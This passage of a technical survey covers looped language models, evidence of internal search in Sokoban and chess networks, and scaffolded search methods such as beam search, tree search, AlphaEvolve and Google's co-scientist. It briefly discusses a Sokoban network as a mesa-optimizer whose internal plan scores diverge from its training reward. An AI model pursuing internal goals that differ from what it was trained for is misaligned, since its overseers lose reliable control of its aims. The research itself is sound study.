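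The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, four runs of a layer are worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different layers, and eight runs are worth about 2.6. The returns diminish quickly. The second run adds about 0.38 of a new layer, the third and fourth add about 0.26 each, and the fifth to eighth about 0.18 each.

For example, suppose an ordinary model has 20 layers and 1 billion parameters. The version with four loops stores only eight layers, or about 410 million parameters. Its four single-use layers count as 4 and its four looped layers count as 4 × 1.9 = 7.6, for a total of 11.6 out of 20, or 58%. It therefore predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as the one with 1 billion.

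Schwethelm and colleagues checked the result on a larger pair of models trained on 47 billion tokens, using about 20 times as much computation as the largest runs in the main experiment. The looped model's error was 0.061 higher, within the range they had seen in smaller models with four loops. This means it typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability.

The exponent φ depends on the design and the training method. Schwethelm and colleagues got φ = 0.65 when they used *hyperconnections*, which let two parallel copies of the hidden state pass between loops and mix. With two loops, some of these models matched or beat the ordinary ones, although the ordinary ones did not have hyperconnections. Training only the later loops directly, a shortcut like the one Geiping and colleagues used, lowered φ to 0.38. The shortcut still reduced the overall error, because it saved about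 30% of the training computation per token and so left enough to train on more data. A developer who looked only at the error would have missed that the loops had become less useful.

All of these values are averages over general text, which may hide what loops are best at. When Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the fit on specific kinds of test, φ was 0.58 for remembered facts and 0.71 for questions about a passage in the prompt. They couldn't get a reliable value for mathematics or reasoning, because the scores of models this small varied too much from one run to the next. The law shows that looping is a poor way to improve general text prediction, but not whether it is a good way to improve reasoning.

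The largest looped language model with a published twin trained on the same data appears to be the 3.5-billion-parameter one from Geiping and colleagues, and that comparison matched parameters but not computation. The comparisons at equal computation used smaller looped models, which store at most 1.36 billion parameters in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 464 million in the larger pair from Schwethelm and colleagues. Schwethelm and colleagues found that φ was 0.44 for the half of their runs that used less computation and 0.49 for the half that used more, a difference too small to show a trend. These results do not establish how much looping would help a model a hundred times as large.

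### Running more loops than in training

The main hope for recurrent depth is that an operator could give a hard problem 100 loops instead of four without retraining the model, but so far this has mostly failed in language models.

Ouro learned with four loops in most of its training. When Zhu and colleagues ran the smaller base model for eight, its MMLU score slipped from 67.5% to 64.5%. The larger Thinking model suffered far more:

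| Ouro 2.6B Thinking (% correct) | 1 loop | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 19.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 39.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 24.3 |

One likely reason for the steeper fall is that the Thinking model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. A slight loss of accuracy on each token hardly affects a multiple-choice answer, but it can make a long solution go wrong. The smaller Thinking model declined less. On most of these tests it scored slightly higher with five loops than with four, then declined with more loops.

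Although more loops made some results worse, harmful answers kept getting rarer up to eight loops when Zhu and colleagues gave the models 330 requests for harmful help. They see this as a sign that extra loops improve safety. The decline might also partly reflect the models losing their ability to give useful answers of any kind, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Varying the number of loops during training makes a model more stable. Geiping and colleagues did this, and an averaged version of their model scored 47% on GSM8K with 64 loops, so there was no collapse of the kind seen in Ouro. But stability has not brought open-ended improvement. Prairie and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, a study of how to make looped language models stable, also varied the loops in training. As Schwethelm and colleagues recount, the error of those models followed

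L(T) = L∞ + Z e^(−zT/μ),

where T is the number of loops in use, μ is the average number in training, and L∞, Z and z come from the fit. The second part of the formula shrinks with each loop. By the time T reaches about μ, there is almost nothing left to gain. The extra loops do no harm, but they're wasted.

Schwethelm and colleagues therefore treat the number of loops as a design choice fixed in training, like the number of layers, rather than a setting to increase later for hard problems. The best number can be very low. *LoopCoder-v2* worked best with two loops, though its parallel design may partly explain this.

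### Puzzle solvers

Much smaller looped networks have produced more striking results on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and the Tiny Recursive Model has at most 7 million, hundreds of times fewer than Ouro in the second case. Their developers trained them on about 1,000 examples each of hard Sudoku grids and large mazes, and separately on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They reported these scores in 2025:

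| Test (% solved) | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55 | 87 |
| Maze-Hard | 75 | 85 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40 | 45 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5 | 8 |

At the time, the ARC-AGI scores beat those of many large language models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then examined the hierarchical model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model solved 32% of the first set of ARC Prize's private puzzles and 2% of the second.

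ARC Prize also changed one part of the system at a time to find the source of the gains. The two-speed hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of it. Much more came from an outer loop, in which the network works on the puzzle again from its latest state. The first extra round raised the score by 13 points. The Tiny Recursive Model fits this explanation, since it dropped the hierarchy, kept the repetition and did better. The puzzle results are therefore decent evidence that looping helps, but only weak evidence for the brain-inspired design that first attracted attention.

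They are also narrow. A network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze or read a question in English. On ARC-AGI, the hierarchical model receives a learned code for each puzzle along with the grid, so it can only attempt puzzles whose worked examples were in its training data. ARC Prize found that training only on the worked examples from the test puzzles still gave a score of 31%, against 41% with the full training set, so most of what the model learned was specific to the puzzles it was tested on.

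A general language model has a different task from a Sudoku network. The Sudoku network can apply one set of rules to a grid of fixed size on every loop, and each training example has a single correct answer for every cell. The language model has to infer from the prompt which rules apply, recall the relevant facts, and produce an answer of no fixed length. Looping can repeat a procedure the network has learned, but a network trained on one kind of puzzle has only one procedure to repeat.

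## Do neural networks search internally?

A looped network could be repeating a search or a reflex, meaning a learned association between how a problem looks and what its answer tends to be. In the delivery problem, a network might have learned to stay on the ring road whenever changing roads is expensive. It would then give the right route without comparing it to any other. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the network searched, so they have to examine its hidden states.

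### What would count as search

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Search also requires more than one candidate plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) distinguish looking ahead along one line of play from comparing several lines, and suggest calling the second "search".

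The twelve running totals in the delivery example would meet this standard, because at each leg the procedure compares the ways of finishing on each road and drops the slower ones.

Researchers usually look for plans with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but the task needs no planning. The paper makes this objection to *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), which used probes to predict features of a model's answer before the model wrote it, and treated success as a sign of planning.

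Stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden state. If a network acts on a plan, editing the plan should change its behavior predictably.

### Planned routes in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game. The network has three layers, each with 32 hidden numbers for every square of the board, and it updates all of them three times before each move.

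They trained probes to read the network's internal numbers for one square and predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own steps. These probes did far better than ones that read the board itself, so the network had computed something the board doesn't directly show. The predictions for all the squares, taken together, formed routes from boxes to targets.

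The routes grew with each update, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a direct route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the routes became steadily better predictions of what the network went on to do.

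To test whether the network followed these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then used the patterns the probes had learned to edit the network's hidden numbers, marking the short route as unused and pointing toward the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player took the longer path 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the longer way 80.6% of the time. Edits of similar size based on untrained probes had these effects 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

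The edits show that the plans control behavior. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker because it came from individual examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) by working out the mechanism in another network of the same design.

They found that 59 of its 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number per square, store planned paths. A high value in a "down" channel means that a box or player on that square will move down. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by about 10%.

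The search works roughly like this:

- Each box and target starts a short piece of path.
- The network's weights extend each piece from square to square, forward from boxes and backward from targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route grow.
- If two routes for a box compete, the one with higher values suppresses the other.

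In a level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network at first, but soon only one was. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. So the network holds several candidate routes, rejects bad ones and acts on the one that remains, which meets all the conditions for search.

The network evaluates routes crudely, however, because its path channels don't record how long a route is. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network choose the longer of two routes. When they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. Reflexes tied to familiar boards would not easily explain that result.

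Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in its path channels don't reflect that penalty. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that a network can score plans internally by a different measure than its training reward.

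### Later moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because a simple reflex was less likely to be enough to solve them.

The researchers' main method was *activation patching*. They made one change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the hidden state for a single square into a run on the original position. If the network's choice changed, that square's hidden state had held information that was important to the choice.

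One important square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most important other square had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from that later square back to the square of the immediate move. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection, a single number, to zero lowered the probability of the right move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

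This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it processes several possible sequences and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. Nobody has yet described how Leela chooses between lines in as much detail as researchers have for networks that play Sokoban.

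Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded Leela's preferred move after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Signs of look-ahead remained, and a probe could read the later move in up to 79% of these puzzles.

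Leela's last layers seem to favor safe moves, but 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the hidden states to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Leela can therefore compute the right move and still play a safer one. The full engine finds these moves if its external search runs long enough.

### Planning a word ahead

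Language models are harder to study because their plans don't correspond to positions on a board. Hanna and Ameisen started with a very small planning problem. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some representation of the noun before it chooses the article.

Researchers studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They broke each model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that ideally each stand for one concept, and looked for features linked to the noun that would follow "a" or "an". Where the right article was "an", turning these features off made the model less likely to write it. Making them five times as strong helped models that had chosen the wrong article. The edits hardly affected cases where the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default. Only the 14-billion-parameter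 model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

Rhyming couplets need a longer plan. A poet who has picked the last word can write a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the models' internal features for one rhyme sound with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models mostly carried the rhyme sound forward and used it near the end of the line.

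These experiments show some planning, but they don't show search, because they don't show a model comparing possible endings. The models are also small by current standards, and planning improved with size. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable Anthropic model, in which a feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole line leading up to that word.

### Changing answers inside a loop

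The models in those experiments were ordinary transformers. A looped model has more opportunity to form and revise an answer before writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) looked for this in Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model from Geiping and colleagues.

Researchers gave Huginn 260 questions with four possible answers each, shuffled the answers into 25 random orders per question, and ran the model for 30 loops each time. After every loop, they passed the hidden state through the model's final layers to get the probability of each answer. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so each set of probabilities is what it would have given if it had stopped after that loop.

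The probabilities usually started out roughly even, then one answer took the lead. Cui and Ye counted a run as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops in a row and a different one later led for at least three and won. The model backtracked in 32% of runs. For example, when asked how to classify a starfish, it first leaned toward "fish", then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of the backtracking runs, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

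Runs with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy than the others, and Cui and Ye conclude that backtracking makes the model more accurate. But they didn't test whether accuracy fell when the model was prevented from backtracking. They compared runs that happened to backtrack with runs that didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Backtracking led to the right answer only 52% of the time, which is still higher than the accuracy of the other runs, about 39% if the 34% is a relative difference.

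It's also unclear whether an early lead means the model has settled on an answer. Huginn scored no better than guessing on MMLU after eight loops, so an early favorite may come from an unfinished calculation. Leela's preferred move also changes from layer to layer. Cui and Ye have one good piece of evidence that the process responds to the alternatives. The probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously irrelevant. This is consistent with the model comparing candidates, but the question supplied them, so the model didn't have to generate any.

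Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a more skeptical conclusion about the same model. They gave it short arithmetic problems, told it to answer without written working, and ran it for 16 loops. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should represent the 6 before the 7. They checked for this order in 67 problems that the model had solved and in which the intermediate result and the final answer were both single digits.

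The expected order didn't appear. The intermediate and final answers both rose quickly in rank during the early loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The two swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues left that question open.

The model's scores also suggest that it did little step-by-step work in its hidden states. Without written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and was 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the test checked the format of the answer.

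The results depend heavily on the decoding method. At the end of each loop, one method gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while another found sensible digits in the same hidden state. Lu and colleagues say that hidden reasoning could exist in a form their tools can't detect.

The two studies are compatible, because Huginn may be able to weigh four answers it is given but not work through a chain of steps to produce a new one. Neither study edited the hidden states to test what controls the answer, so the evidence for search is much weaker in Huginn than in the Sokoban network.

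### Puzzle solvers that settle into an answer

The small looped networks that solve Sudoku seem to work less like a systematic search. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* examined one of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, and found that it forms a hypothesis early. Its hidden activity then falls into an *attractor* (a state or cycle that a loop stays in once it enters), in this case a nearly repeating pattern that mostly stabilizes the answer instead of improving it.

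Different starting states led the network into different attractors. When a run failed, the network stayed in a stable wrong state. A systematic search would detect that two cells in the same row held the same number and backtrack. The word "search" in the title therefore describes movement through possible hidden states, a looser meaning than comparing and rejecting candidate solutions.

The related Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail on puzzles much easier than those it trained on. On hard puzzles of the kind it trained on, it keeps the right answer once it has found it. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) tested it on grids with only one row or even one cell missing, and it kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time. It often reached the right answer and then changed it, and sometimes it never solved a grid with a single blank. A program that checked each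 digit against the rules would solve these puzzles easily, so the network has probably learned a way of moving toward solutions that works best on familiar kinds of grid.

### Several branches in one hidden state

The most ambitious claim about internal search concerns continuous thought. A hidden state might hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought has to choose one. The Coconut paper suggested that its model used this ability to carry out a *breadth-first search*, which explores every branch to the same depth before going deeper.

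This is possible in theory. Take a network of one-way links in which A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. Give every point its own list of numbers, with all the lists at right angles to each other so that they don't interfere. After one step, the hidden state could be

h₁ = (b + c) / √2,

where b and c are the lists for B and C. The next forward pass could find every link that starts at a point in h₁ and add up the lists for where those links end, giving

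h₂ = (d + e) / √2.

To check whether the search has reached D, the model multiplies h₂ by d, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is 1/√2 if the search has reached D and 0 if it hasn't. Reaching a target five links away takes five steps, however many branches there are, while a written chain that follows one branch at a time may have to go back and try others. But each branch's signal gets weaker as the number of branches grows. With 100 equally strong branches, each has a strength of 1/√100 = 0.1, and a real network has to pick it out from everything else in the hidden state.

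The evidence that trained models search internally is mixed. When the Coconut model was made to return to writing after different numbers of continuous thoughts, several possible next steps often had substantial probability at first, and the choice narrowed after more thoughts. A breadth-first search would produce this pattern, but so would a model that was merely unsure which step to take.

Test scores also leave open whether neural networks search internally. On ProsQA, logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories, Coconut scored about 97% and a model that wrote out its reasoning scored about 78%. But a version of Coconut with the same staged training and no continuous thoughts scored about 96%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the training method rather than from holding several branches in a continuous thought.

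A better test would remove one branch from the hidden state and check whether the model loses only the paths that follow from it. In the closest result, removing the connections between two competing routes in a Sokoban-playing network left both routes active. Representing several routes at once is easier for that network than for Coconut, because it can store them on different squares and in different channels, while a continuous thought has to fit every branch into one list of numbers.

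## How does a scaffold generate and rank plans?

A search run by an outer program is much easier to describe than one in a model's hidden states, because a programmer wrote the procedure. It can work with whole plans or parts of plans.

### Sampling whole plans

The simplest method, *majority vote*, doesn't need an evaluator. The program sends the model the same question k times, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the attempts differ. It then returns the final answer that appears most often:

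answer = argmax_y (number of attempts that end in y).

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, even though most attempts are wrong. But if one wrong answer appears in 45% of attempts, taking more samples makes the program more likely to return it.

Voting also depends on separate attempts producing identical answers. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out that voting works only when the range of possible outputs is limited, as in a multiple-choice test. Two travel plans or computer programs will rarely match word for word.

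*Best-of-N*, the method that chose among ten sampled delivery routes, uses an evaluator's scores instead of counting how often each answer appears. It can therefore pick a right answer that appears only once in 100 attempts, but it can also pick an equally rare wrong answer if the evaluator overrates it. Some systems reduce this risk by adding up the scores of all attempts that reached the same answer.

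### Scoring partial plans

A scaffold that waits for a complete plan before evaluating it wastes computation if the mistake comes early. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In about 60% of GPT-4's written solutions, the first equation already made it impossible to reach 24.

*Beam search* drops such attempts before the model finishes them:

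1. Ask the model for several possible first steps.
2. Score the resulting partial plans and keep the best b of them.
3. Ask for several ways to continue each plan that remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans are complete, then return the best.

The number b, or *beam width*, can change which route the program finds. Suppose the program in the delivery problem scores each partial route by the minutes used so far. With b = 1, it keeps only the motorway after the first leg, because 10 minutes beats 12 and 15. The route it finds then switches to the ring road and stays there, for a total of 52 minutes. With b = 2, the program also keeps the ring road after the first leg and finds the 49-minute route. It scores 12 partial or full routes with b = 1 and 21 with b = 2, compared with 81 possible full routes.

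Tree of Thoughts was an early version of this kind of search for language models. Yao and colleagues call each step a "thought" and let the designer choose its size. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates, but big enough for the evaluator to judge. For short thoughts, they had the model list several options in one reply, which avoids duplicates. For longer ones, such as a plan for a piece of writing, they sampled each option separately.

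In the Game of 24, a thought is one equation. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program then prompts the same model to rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For example, 5, 5 and 14 can make 24 because they add up to it, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small.

The program requests this judgement three times per candidate and keeps the five best. Most of its requests therefore go to the evaluator. If five partial solutions each led to eight proposals, the program would make five requests to generate the proposals and 120 to score them.

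For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used *depth-first search* instead. The program follows the most promising partial solution until the solution is complete or the evaluator rates it hopeless, then goes back to the last point with an untried option.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't return to a plan it has dropped. *Monte Carlo tree search* can, because it keeps a record of every branch and divides its effort between those that have done well and those it has hardly tried. Schultz and colleagues used it for the external search in their work on board games. Each round has four steps:

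1. **Selection.** Starting from the top of the tree, follow the branch with the highest selection score until reaching a point with an untried option.
2. **Expansion.** Add one untried option to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** Complete the plan quickly, for instance with random choices, and score the result. Many systems with a neural network skip this and have the network score the partial plan.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the result to the record of every branch on the path. Despite the name, this doesn't change the model's parameters.

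A standard selection score, called UCT, is

U = w/n + c √(ln N / n),

where w is the total of the results from a branch, n is the number of times the program has tried that branch, and N is the number of times it has visited the point where the branches divide. The first term is the average result. The second is a bonus for branches with few tries, and c sets its size.

For the delivery problem, let the result of a complete route be (80 − minutes) / 40, so that faster routes score higher. Suppose the program has done 20 rounds and c is 0.4.

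| Road for leg 1 | Tries | Average result | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Ring road | 5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Town streets | 5 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The bonus for the ring road is 0.4 × √(ln 20 / 5) ≈ 0.31. The program selects the ring road, although the motorway has the better average so far. If this round produces the 49-minute route, the result is 31/40 ≈ 0.78, and the ring road's average rises to about 0.50 over six tries. After the last round, the program usually takes the most-tried branch at each point.

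In systems guided by a neural network, the bonus usually also depends on the network's estimate of how likely each step is to be good. This matters for language models, which can continue a plan in far more ways than a program could try.

### Evolution and tournaments

Tree search builds a plan step by step, while *evolutionary search* starts with complete solutions and changes them. The scaffold keeps a population of scored solutions, picks one or more good ones as parents, and asks the model to improve or combine them. It scores the result, adds it to the population and repeats. This method suits computer programs and engineering designs because there is always a complete version to test. Most evolutionary systems deliberately keep some variety in the population, because always picking the highest scorer as the parent would soon fill it with near-copies.

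A *tournament* ranks candidates by comparing them in pairs, which helps when nobody can give a research idea a meaningful score on its own. The simplest version counts wins. In *EvoSci* (2026), a language model compares pairs of research ideas and judges which one a leading AI conference accepted. The winner gets a point, and the total points after five rounds determine the ranking.

Other systems use *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If candidates A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is

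E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the change. Suppose K is 32. If two candidates start at 1200, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. A candidate rated 1400 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1200, so it gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

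*EvoScientist* (2026) uses Elo ratings because they give a fairly stable ranking when individual judgements are unreliable. They also don't require comparing every pair of ideas, which would take 4,950 comparisons for 100 ideas. But the ratings are only relative, so the best of 100 bad ideas will still have a high rating.

### What each kind of evaluator can detect

**An exact checker** applies fixed rules. It might run a program on test cases, simulate a design, or use a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the candidate looks, but it covers only the property it was programmed to check. Tests miss any bug that none of them triggers, and a simulator misses whatever its model of the world leaves out. A proof assistant doesn't check whether the formal statement means what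 the mathematician intended.

**A trained scorer of final answers**, or *outcome reward model*, learns from solutions marked right or wrong and estimates the chance that a new one is right. It can rank answers when no exact checker exists. It may give a high score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, because its training labels only mark whether the final answer is right. It can also overrate solutions unlike those in its training data, which a large search is more likely to find.

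**A trained scorer of steps**, or *process reward model*, gives each step its own score. The training labels may come from people who mark each step as right or wrong, or from a program that has a model finish the solution many times from each step and counts how often it succeeds. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90. The lowest score shows where the solution probably went wrong, and the product, about 0.23, can serve as a score for the whole. Scoring each step also makes these models useful for beam search. But a scorer trained only on whether steps are correct may give high scores to a series of true statements that don't help solve the problem. One trained on success rates can detect such dead ends, although it may penalise a good step that the model can't follow up.

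**A language model acting as a judge** reads the candidates with a description of what to look for. It needs no special training and can assess qualities that are hard to check with code, such as clarity or originality. Its verdict can depend on irrelevant details, such as which of two candidates comes first. The model can also lack facts it needs. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave their AI reviewer already-published ideas. It rated the ideas' novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

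If the judge and the generator are the same model, they are likely to share blind spots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, argues more broadly that debates, tournaments and AI reviewers are all forms of one model grading another. More rounds can average out random errors in the judge's verdicts, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

### AlphaEvolve

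Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search over computer programs. A person decides what counts as a good solution, and the system looks for one (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025).

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function called `evaluate` that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The starting program can be very basic.

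The **prompt sampler** picks a parent program and several others from the database as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. It can add equations, research papers or instructions from the user. It can also vary the wording at random and evolve the instructions in a separate database.

The original version used two Gemini 2.0 models. The faster one, Flash, produced many proposals, while the stronger one, Pro, occasionally supplied better ones. They usually wrote their proposals as edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.

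AlphaEvolve evaluates each proposed edit with ordinary code, which applies the edit and runs the `evaluate` function on the new program. To save time, users can arrange the tests from easy to hard so that weak programs fail early. Testing a single candidate can still take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. Users can also have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity, in which case AlphaEvolve no longer relies only on exact checks.

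New programs go into the database with their scores. Its design draws on two older methods for preserving variety. One keeps the best solution of each of several types, not just the best overall. The other evolves several groups of solutions separately and occasionally moves some of them between groups.

AlphaEvolve can evolve a solution directly, but it often works better to evolve a program that searches for solutions. Novikov and colleagues used this approach to find ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. Each candidate was a program that looked for multiplication recipes. The evaluator ran it from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it did so. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each recipe to the nearest whole or half, so that an approximate recipe couldn't pass as an exact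 one. This led to a recipe with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, one fewer than the best previous method of its kind.

For many other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve ran one search inside another. A language model wrote programs that searched for solutions, and each new program received the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs tended to make large improvements to poor solutions, and later ones specialised in fine-tuning good ones.

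This design only works for problems that a computer can score. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, which describes the commercial version, says that a plain-language request isn't enough without working code. Defining the score can also be difficult. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to include.

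### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist has language models debate hypotheses about a disease, then gives a scientist a ranked list of hypotheses and proposed experiments to consider. AlphaEvolve can't rank these hypotheses, because it scores candidates with a program and no program can check which hypothesis is true.

Gottweis and colleagues built it from a supervisor and six specialised *agents*. In the version they tested, every agent was a Gemini 2.0 model with its own instructions, and some had tools such as web search.

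| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Runs the tournament |
| Proximity | Measures how similar the hypotheses are and groups related ones |
| Evolution | Combines, simplifies or improves high-ranking hypotheses |
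| Meta-review | Looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, then writes feedback and a final overview |

The supervisor decides how much computing to give each job, partly from statistics on which ways of producing hypotheses have worked best so far.

The reflection agent first reviews each new hypothesis quickly, without web search, and removes those that are obviously flawed or unoriginal. It then gives the remaining hypotheses a full review with a literature search. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately, so that it doesn't reject a good central idea because of a wrong detail.

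Hypotheses enter the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200. The ranking agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through a multi-turn debate and lower-ranked ones in a single turn, which saves computation. It tends to pair similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and high-ranking ones. Gottweis and colleagues found that the debate format reduced the effect of the order in which the hypotheses appeared.

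The evolution agent adds its revised version of a hypothesis as a new competitor and keeps the original, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis. The meta-review agent's feedback goes into the other agents' prompts for the next round. For example, if most reviews of a proposed drug for a brain disease include the objection that it can't get from the blood into the brain, the feedback can add a check for this to every later review. The system improves its output during a run without changing the models' parameters.

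Scientists can add their own hypotheses and reviews during the run, and they choose which proposals to test in the laboratory. In one project on leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the results.

The Elo ratings come from the system's own judgements, and Gottweis and colleagues say they aren't an independent measure of truth. In one test, the reflection agent's reviews did little better than chance at separating correct from incorrect solutions, even with the meta-review feedback. The laboratory experiments provide the independent check, but they happen after the search and can cover only a few candidates.

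### Parallel reasoning in current products

AI companies now sell systems that run several lines of reasoning at once, but they publish much less about how these systems work. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that Deep Think generates many ideas at the same time and can revise or combine them before it answers. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) reports that Jack Rae of Google DeepMind described parallel chains of thought that can "integrate with each other". *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) says that the later version also explores several hypotheses at once.

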